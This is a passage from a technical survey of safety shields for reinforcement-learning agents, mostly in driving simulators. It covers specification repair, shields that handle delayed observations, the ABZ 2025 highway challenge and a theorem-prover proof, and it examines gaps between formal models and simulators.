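When an assumption is broken, the model automaton enters its error state. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal to correct the specification and compute a new shield. The specifications are written in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that states what the system guarantees as long as the environment meets certain assumptions. Assumptions and guarantees can both include rules for every step and conditions that must become true again and again. Programs can solve GR(1) games much faster than games for full LTL. The resulting shield keeps the goals reachable but doesn't force the agent to pursue them.

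When something violates an assumption, the program pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what just happened. It then checks whether a shield still exists. If none does, it computes how the environment could defeat the system and weakens the guarantees too.

One test problem is a pump in a mine. It has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the original specification assumes that the two never occur together. When they do, the repair changes the first rule so that the pump no longer has to run at high water if there is methane. In the other test, the computer game Seaquest, a submarine suddenly uses oxygen twice as fast as assumed. The adaptive shields met the repaired rules in every test episode, while shields that kept the original assumptions failed in all of them. In Seaquest, the agent with the adaptive shield earned an average reward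 of 59, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed event and that a shield exists for that specification. But the new guarantees may be weaker than the old ones, which is a serious problem for a car. Suppose the lorry pulls out 10 metres ahead when the shield assumed at least 20. A repaired assumption of 10 metres would limit the car to 18 metres per second beside the lorries, but the car is already travelling at 20 metres per second. If the lorry brakes fully, the car cannot avoid a crash, so the program can find a shield only by weakening the rule against collisions. The car also cannot pause at that speed while the program searches for a repair, whereas the submarine still has some oxygen left when the program detects the problem.

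Repairing an assumption therefore helps more with the next cut-in than with the one that reveals the mistake. Repair suits assumptions that fail gradually or without immediate harm, such as an assumed gap that proves too optimistic while the car is still moving slowly enough to avoid harm.

### Learning the model from data

A program can learn a model from the agent's experience instead of correcting one written by an engineer. Tappler and colleagues start with a shield that allows every action, because there is no data yet. They record which labels follow which actions, arrange the records in a tree, and merge branches with statistically similar futures. This produces a small MDP, from which they compute a probabilistic shield. The agent then collects more data with this shield in place, and the program uses the data to learn a better model.

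Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, trains a task policy and a backup policy that tries only to stay safe. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk is over the limit, the backup policy takes over. If the probabilities are known, the safety guarantee holds from the first step. If the program has to learn them, the guarantee requires a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

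(*H*/ε′)² |*S*| log(|*A*||*S*|/δ)

where *H* is the horizon, ε′ the permitted error in the risk, δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails at a step, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. For the braking game with its 44 states and three actions, a horizon of 10 steps, an error of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 350 million visits to each combination, apart from a constant factor. RECREG can also estimate the risks directly without learning a model, but then the proof covers only what happens once the estimates have converged.

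*ProSh* (2025) also works without a model. It estimates how much of a safety budget each action will use, and the agent can exceed the budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the estimates and γ is the discount. The excess disappears as the estimates improve. With a discount of 0.99, however, an error of only 0.01 permits an excess of 0.99, so the bound is weak early in training.

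*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safety of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. Its motivating example is a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to stop when the light changes.

| Method | Protection before there is enough data | Tests |
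|---|---|---|
| Robust shields | The full bound at the chosen confidence, if a shield exists at all | Grid worlds, Pacman, media streaming |
| Learned automata | None at first | Slippery grid worlds |
| RECREG with learned risks | No guarantee | Grid worlds, Pacman, Seaquest, simulated robots |
| Manoeuvre shields | No guarantee, but fewer violations | Street grid with pedestrians |

The robust shields are safe from the start of training only because someone has already collected their data in a simulator that can be set to any state. With the other methods, the learning agent has to collect the missing data itself, including data from crashes.

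The street grid used by Ascari and colleagues most closely resembles traffic. The agent has to reach a goal, and pedestrians occupy the shortest route during school hours. In one version, the agent has a 30 per cent chance of repeating its previous move, to imitate inertia. On the larger map, a shield that learned during training reduced violations by 87 per cent compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same manoeuvres. When safety estimates were learned beforehand, violations were close to zero.

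They were not exactly zero because the shield can still let the agent choose a dangerous manoeuvre. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by the estimated probability that the manoeuvre is safe, and rescales the results. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of choosing a manoeuvre that has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe, and otherwise chooses a completely safe one, it will still choose the dangerous one 47 per cent of the time with the shield. The agent's sensors were also free of errors, and the hazards were pedestrians and a military zone and did not include drivers who might cut in.

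## What have tests in driving simulators shown?

In driving simulators, guarded cars have crashed rarely or never, even with driving agents that crashed in every run without the guard. But the tests are short, and only some use a shield computed from a model. Other teams wrote their safety rules by hand, and one team proved a formula with a theorem prover. The tests also revealed several mismatches between the simulators and the models on which the guarantees rest.

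The oldest test, from 2018, is mainly of historical interest. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a car to drive clockwise around a block on a pixel map. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The obstacles were stationary walls, so the test didn't cover the difficulties that other road users cause.

### Braking on old information

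In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues describe what they call the first use of shields in a realistic driving simulator. They added post-posed shields to CARLA and tested them at an intersection without traffic lights and at a pedestrian crossing. The shielded driver was CARLA's default driver, which they had modified to drive recklessly, rather than a learned agent.

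Their shields account for observations that arrive late. If every observation arrives δ steps late, the shield has both cars' positions from δ steps ago and its own car's actions since then, but not the other car's actions. It allows an action only if that action is safe in every situation that could have arisen since then.

The algorithm solves the ordinary game first and then adds one step of delay at a time. If the last observed state is *s* and the car has since taken the actions *a*₁ to *a*_δ, the shield starts from the set

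λ_δ(*s*, *a*₁…*a*_δ) = ⋂ λ_{δ−1}(*s*′, *a*₂…*a*_δ)

where the intersection covers every state *s*′ that could follow *s* after *a*₁. The algorithm then removes actions that would later leave the car with no safe choice. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can drop it before the next round.

A delay does no harm if the surroundings have only one possible move. *Towards Responsible AI*, the 2025 thesis that retells the study, points out that the shield can then work out the present state from the old observation and its own car's actions. In the game with the stationary obstacle, for example, a delay would make no difference. But a pedestrian who can move 1 metre per step may be 3 metres from the last observed position after three steps, so the car has to brake earlier.

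The model of the crossing records each car's distance from the middle in steps of 2 metres, up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, up to 20. That makes 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations per car and about 1.15 million for the two cars together. Every half-second, each car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, brakes at the same rate or coasts.

The CARLA results on braking appear only as graphs, but a simpler test in the same study puts a number on the cost of delay. A robot collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent them from colliding. The last two columns are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps:

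| Delay in steps | Computing time, crossing | Computing time, pedestrians | Robot's score | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 13 s | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 48 s | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 167 s | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

After the first step of delay, computing time rises by a factor of about 3.5 per step. This is roughly as expected with three actions, since each further step triples the number of action sequences the shield has to store. In the thesis's grid world, a preemptive shield led to higher scores than the post-posed one at every delay, for example 50.1 against 42.5 with no delay and 30.2 against 26.8 with three steps.

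In CARLA, the shield with no delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it intervened earlier and often switched on and off, because it was designed for the worst case, which usually didn't happen. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds at the crossing and saw no collisions, but they don't report how often the reckless driver crashed without the shield.

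In the pedestrian tests, the car never broke the safety rule, but the shield occasionally reached a state in which it allowed no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretisation errors. The shield would always have had an action to allow if the model had been an over-approximation and the car had started in a winning state, so at least one of these conditions failed and the guarantee did not cover those drives.

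Their model makes such failures likely because each pair of actions in its game leads to exactly one next state, whereas a sound grid often has to list several. For example, a car at 3 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in a step, so on a grid of 2-metre cells it may or may not reach the next cell.

They tried to make up for the coarse grid by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. This is cautious when a car approaches a pedestrian, but not always at an intersection. A car that is too close to stop has to get across before another car arrives, and overestimating its acceleration can make a dangerous situation look safe. Underestimating the other car's braking can be just as misleading, because that car might stop in the middle and block the way.

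The weak brakes in the model probably helped to prevent collisions. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, a car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, the whole length of the modelled road. At 5 metres per second squared, it would need 40 metres.

### When do two cars collide?

The shield for the crossing treats a state as a collision if both cars are equally far from the middle. This rule excludes harmless situations, such as two cars on different roads that are both 60 metres away, and misses some real collisions.

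Suppose the model measures distances from the centres of the cars, and each car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. One car is in the middle of the crossing and the other is 2 metres short of the middle. The second car's front is then 25 centimetres past the middle, so the cars overlap, yet the model records distances of 0 and 2 metres and classifies the state as safe.

Cars can also collide between two checks. A car 4 metres from the middle at 16 metres per second and another 2 metres from it at 8 metres per second both get there after a quarter of a second. If the shield checks every half second, the cars would be at different distances from the middle at the checks before and after the crash. The model's distance scale ends at the middle, so whether the shield would detect the crash depends on how the model treats cars that have passed that point.

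The rule's excessive strictness may partly compensate for these gaps, because cars that never draw level on the approach will often reach the crossing at different times. But a lead of 2 metres satisfies the rule and is too short for real cars, so the computed shield does not guarantee that they won't collide.

A better rule would forbid the two cars from being close to the middle at the same time. With cars of this size on perpendicular roads, they can touch only if both centres are within about 3.2 metres of the middle. Adding 5 metres to that distance would cover the time between half-second checks at speeds up to 20 metres per second.

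The rule for pedestrians has a different kind of gap. Under it, a state is unsafe only if the car is faster than 2 metres per second, less than 5 metres from the pedestrian and farther from the crossing than the pedestrian is. A car could therefore hit someone at 7 kilometres per hour without breaking the rule. Some such exception is unavoidable, since no shield can stop a pedestrian from walking into a slow or stationary car. The model also limits pedestrians to 2 metres per second, which a running child can easily exceed.

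### The motorway challenge

For its 2025 meeting, the formal methods conference ABZ set the task of making a learned driver safe on a simulated motorway. The organisers supplied a written specification, the simulator highway-env and several drivers trained with deep Q-learning. In training, the ordinary drivers received penalties for collisions and rewards for going fast and keeping right, while the adversarial drivers received rewards for colliding, going fast and changing lanes often.

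*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* describes a safety program that Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues at the University of Bergamo wrote by hand. The program, which they call an enforcer, corrects the driver's actions as a post-posed shield would. It slows the car if the gap in front is shorter than a safe distance, which they take from the "responsibility-sensitive safety" formula by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

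The tests covered four variants. "Slower" contains only this rule, and "Faster" also speeds the car up when the gap is large. "Keep right" adds a rule that moves the car into the right-hand lane whenever that lane is free. "Super safe" is the most cautious, because it calculates the safe distance as if the car were at top speed and the vehicle in front were standing still.

Each row of the table covers 50 runs of up to 100 seconds, with one decision per second:

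| Road and driver | Enforcer | Crashes | Mean distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, ordinary | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| One lane, ordinary | Super safe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| One lane, ordinary | Slower | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| One lane, ordinary | Faster | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| One lane, adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| One lane, adversarial | Super safe | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
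| One lane, adversarial | Slower | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| One lane, adversarial | Faster | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Three lanes, ordinary | None | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| Three lanes, ordinary | Keep right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | None | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| Three lanes, adversarial | Keep right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Bombarda and colleagues repeated all the tests with two decisions per second. Altogether, 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer ended in a crash, compared with 1 of 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from drivers that had learned to collide. The other ten all came from ordinary drivers on the three-lane road, in 100 runs. With the enforcer, ordinary drivers had no crashes in another 100 runs there. The improvement for ordinary drivers is still clear, but it is much smaller than the improvement in the combined totals.

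The most cautious variant, "super safe", brought the ordinary driver almost to a standstill. It brakes so early that the vehicle in front soon disappears from view. The enforcer acts only when a vehicle is in view ahead, so it then stops acting, and the ordinary driver slows to a stop because the road ahead is empty. The adversarial driver always tries to go faster, so it covered 1.34 kilometres with the same enforcer.

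"Faster" avoids this problem by overruling the driver even when the driver's choice is safe. It therefore does some of the driving itself, whereas a computed shield interferes as little as possible. With the adversarial driver on one lane, "Slower" changed 51 of the 100 actions in every run. The car probably alternated between accelerating as the driver chose and slowing when the enforcer stepped in, which would be unpleasant for passengers.

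### What the model checker proved

Bombarda and colleagues tried to verify the enforcer before running it. They first wrote its requirements in LTL, in the form "always, if this condition holds, then that action follows". Their model checker, nuXmv, could not prove these formulas, so they rewrote them as invariants (conditions that must hold in every state), which it did prove. One invariant is that if the gap is no longer than the safe distance, the next action is to slow down.

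These proofs show that the program follows its own rules, but not that slowing down prevents a collision, because the invariants don't describe how the car moves. Unlike a computed shield, the enforcer relies on the safe-distance formula to prevent collisions, and therefore on the car braking as hard as the formula assumes.

The enforcer also needs a complete view of the traffic, which it did not have in the one run that crashed. The simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead. On the three-lane road, all four can be in other lanes, which leaves the vehicle ahead in the agent's own lane off the list. In the crash, that vehicle entered the list only as the agent's car overtook one of the others, and with one decision per second, the enforcer reacted too late.

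With two decisions per second, the same set-up produced no crashes in 50 runs, or in another 50 that the team added. However, if the crash rate were still 1 in 50, there would be a 13 per cent chance of seeing no crashes in 100 runs. The team acknowledges that rare failures may still be possible.

A shield could account for the missing vehicles by assuming the worst. Any vehicle missing from a full list is at least as far away as the fourth one on it, so the shield could act as if a stationary vehicle stood at that distance in the car's own lane. The car would then drive slowly in dense traffic. The shield could make the same assumption at the end of the visible range, 200 metres away. Bombarda and colleagues note that the safe distance can exceed 200 metres, but their enforcer does nothing when no vehicle is in view.

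The program was fast enough for its task. At two decisions per second, it added at most about 6 seconds of computing to a run of 100 simulated seconds, or roughly 30 milliseconds per decision.

### Checking a ranked list of actions

*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) computes the permitted actions during the drive. At each decision, the learned driver ranks its actions. A program updates a formal model with the current positions and speeds, and a model checker looks for a way the top-ranked action could break the safety rule before the next decision. If it finds one, it checks the next action in the ranking. The search is short because it looks only one decision ahead.

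The rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below 2 seconds. Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The 2-second threshold follows Japanese and United Nations guidelines on emergency action.

The rule does not always leave enough room to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary queue 65 metres away has 2.2 seconds to collision, so it satisfies the rule. But if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop. At that braking rate, any car faster than 20 metres per second can obey the rule and still be unable to avoid a stationary vehicle. The check can therefore allow the car to reach a state with no acceptable actions, which the backward algorithm would have discarded in advance.

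Tran and colleagues tested the method on one-lane and three-lane motorways. They report that it effectively prevented collisions with very little loss of efficiency, but their summary gives no crash rates or distances to compare with the results from Bergamo.

*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) analyses how well an agent's driving withstands disturbances, but does not shield the agent. It uses statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs.

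### A proof without a grid

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, the Karlsruhe team of Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) describes the cars with differential equations instead of a grid and uses a theorem prover to show that the cars never collide. The proof covers continuous motion over unlimited time. It holds for all values of the speed limit, braking power and reaction time that satisfy a few basic conditions, such as that the car can brake.

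For a car behind another, the proof relies on the condition

*d* + *w*²/2*B* − *v*²/2*b* > *L*

where *d* is the distance between the cars' positions and *L* the length of a car. The car in front has speed *w* and can brake at up to *B*. The car behind has speed *v* and can always brake at *b* or more. The left side is the spare distance between the two cars after both have braked to a stop. It cannot fall while the car behind brakes, so braking is always a safe fallback.

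An action other than braking needs more room. If the car accelerates at *a* for up to *T* seconds before the next decision, the left side must exceed *L* by more than

(*a*/*b* + 1)(*vT* + *aT*²/2)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it first accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for one second, it covers 22.5 metres and then needs 62.5 metres to stop, which is 45 metres more in total.

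The prover checked the main theorem for one car following another in about 15 seconds, compared with 41 hours for the proved grid for the bouncing ball. However, people first had to find the right condition for the car theorem.

Prebet and colleagues also consider only a single lane, and they treat a car in front and a car behind as separate cases. The fallback is to brake when the other car is in front and to accelerate when it is behind. A car between two others might need to do both at once, so the two theorems do not guarantee its safety. The tests covered only driving behind another car.

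### What the proved shield did in the simulator

Prebet and colleagues trained their own neural network because the drivers supplied for the challenge did not fit the written specification. They then combined the network with the proved condition in two programs. One checks the network's choice and replaces an unsafe action with a fallback, as a post-posed shield does. The other uses a method by Fulton and Platzer to pick the allowed action that the network scores highest.

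Each version drove from 1,000 starting positions from which the car could still avoid a crash. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the network on its own crashed in 996 runs, and neither guarded version crashed at all. The average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47 with both guarded versions. The one that used the network's scores kept its speed in 6.3 per cent of steps, while the one with the fallback never did.

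The network drove badly in these tests because its training had hardly prepared it for emergency stops. In the simulator's normal traffic, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from congestion research, and rarely brake hard. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator starts its drives from too narrow a range of situations.

They trained a second network with these faults in mind. About 80 per cent of its training drives started from positions where a crash was avoidable, and cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. This network had no crashes in 1,000 unguarded tests with a braking car in front.

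Although the second network had completed a thousand clean runs, a verifier for neural networks found more than 11,000 regions of input in which the network could choose an unsafe action. When the team started simulations from a representative point in each region, 4,852 crashed in normal traffic and 8,713 crashed when the car in front braked. The earlier runs had not exposed these failures because random tests mostly sample ordinary situations, while the verifier searched specifically for inputs where the network fails.

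### Where the model and the simulator disagreed

The Karlsruhe team call the difference between their model and the simulator the "model2sim gap". They found several mismatches:

- **The brake did not always brake.** In the specification, "brake" slows the car. For the supplied drivers, the same action lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then steers the car towards the target. A car at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up.
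- **The brakes were too good.** The specification allows the car's braking power to vary, but the simulator always provides the maximum. A network trained there learns to rely on brakes that it may not have.
- **Speeds left the permitted range.** The simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the limit, which would have switched the shield off. The team widened the range to keep it working.

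The first mismatch also affects the Bergamo results. Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied drivers, so their "slower" action presumably lowered a target speed in the same way. If so, the car did not brake as the safe-distance formula assumes, and the low number of crashes is an experimental finding that the formula does not explain.

Fulton and Platzer's method normally includes a monitor that compares the traffic with the model at every step. In early experiments, the two differed so often that the monitor would have disabled the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore made it check only whether the car was still in a state covered by the proof. The clean results came from a simulator that did not match the shield's model, so the theorem alone does not guarantee them.

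The simulations also produced crashes that seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 of the simulations in normal traffic and 40 of those with a braking car, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop in time. The cause was the simulator's arithmetic, which calculates motion in short steps. The crashes disappeared when the team shortened the steps.

For example, suppose a simulator updates a car ten times a second and moves it at the speed it had at the start of each step. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared then takes 41 metres to stop instead of 40. With a hundred updates a second, it takes 40.1 metres. If the car starts braking with exactly 40 metres of room, the extra metre causes a crash that would not happen on a road.

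### Driving studies from 2026

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that computing a shield for a small motorway model took from 0.1 seconds, with two lanes and a fixed speed, to 50 seconds, with three lanes and a variable speed. Learning decision trees that explain the shield's choices took another 1 to 17 seconds.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger learning system in CARLA. It contains up to 11 networks, each trained for a different set of available actions. A hand-written table lists which actions are safe, depending on whether the car is far enough from the vehicles in front and behind, in its own lane and the next one. If one network proposes an unsafe action, the system switches to a network that doesn't have that action.

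In normal traffic, the system had no collisions with two lanes, with several lanes, or when joining and leaving the motorway. In the hostile traffic, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way in front when the learned car came near:

| Situation | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0% | 7.1% |
| Several lanes | 0% | 13.4% |
| Joining the motorway | 0% | 4.6% |
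| Leaving the motorway | 0% | 7.3% |

The collisions are to be expected when other drivers cut in at distances the safety rule does not allow for. The table of safe actions also lacks a proven safe option for some situations. If the car is too close to the vehicles in front and behind and cannot change lanes, the table lists keeping the same speed as "safe", although nothing shows that this avoids a crash.

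A sound shield would keep the collision rate at zero for any driver, but here the rate depended heavily on the driver. In the final tests in normal two-lane traffic, neither the new system nor an older method that also checks each action against a safe distance had any collisions. In hostile two-lane traffic, the older method collided in 62 per cent of runs and the new system in 7.1 per cent. Yan and colleagues report that the new system had no collisions during training, even in hostile traffic, which is harder to explain.

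The conditions were also easier than on a typical highway. The learned car was limited to 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 metres per second. The program read every vehicle's exact position from CARLA's records instead of using cameras or radar. The team plans to add perception as a step towards real-world tests.

### Testing the model instead of counting crashes

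Simulator tests of this kind cover very little distance. The 800 guarded runs from Bergamo add up to about 22 hours and 1,100 kilometres, whereas the driving agents trained in Gigaflow averaged millions of simulated kilometres between incidents. Crash counts from a few hundred short runs cannot show that a shield improves on such a record.

A much faster way to test a guarantee is to check its premise that the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every move the car or the traffic can make. A single move that the model excludes disproves this, even if nobody crashes. A program can compare each simulated step with the model's list of successors. At two checks per second, a 40-second drive provides 80 tests. The monitor that the Karlsruhe team had to relax was a check of this kind.

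Such a test can refute a model but cannot confirm it. If the simulated traffic never brakes hard, the test cannot reveal that the model underestimates hard braking. Testers therefore have to create difficult situations on purpose. For a computed shield, they could start the car at the edge of the winning region and have the other vehicles make the moves that come closest to forcing a crash. A small error in the model is most dangerous in these situations, and random traffic rarely produces them.

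When the model and the simulator disagree, either could be wrong. In the emergency stops that ended in a crash, the simulator's arithmetic was at fault. In the braking game, the model was wrong to let the car change speed instantly, and a simulator with realistic braking would have exposed the error on the first drive. If the simulator had also let the car change speed instantly, the car would have passed every test. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when different people have built the model and the simulator, and when someone has compared the simulator's braking and steering with measurements from a real car.
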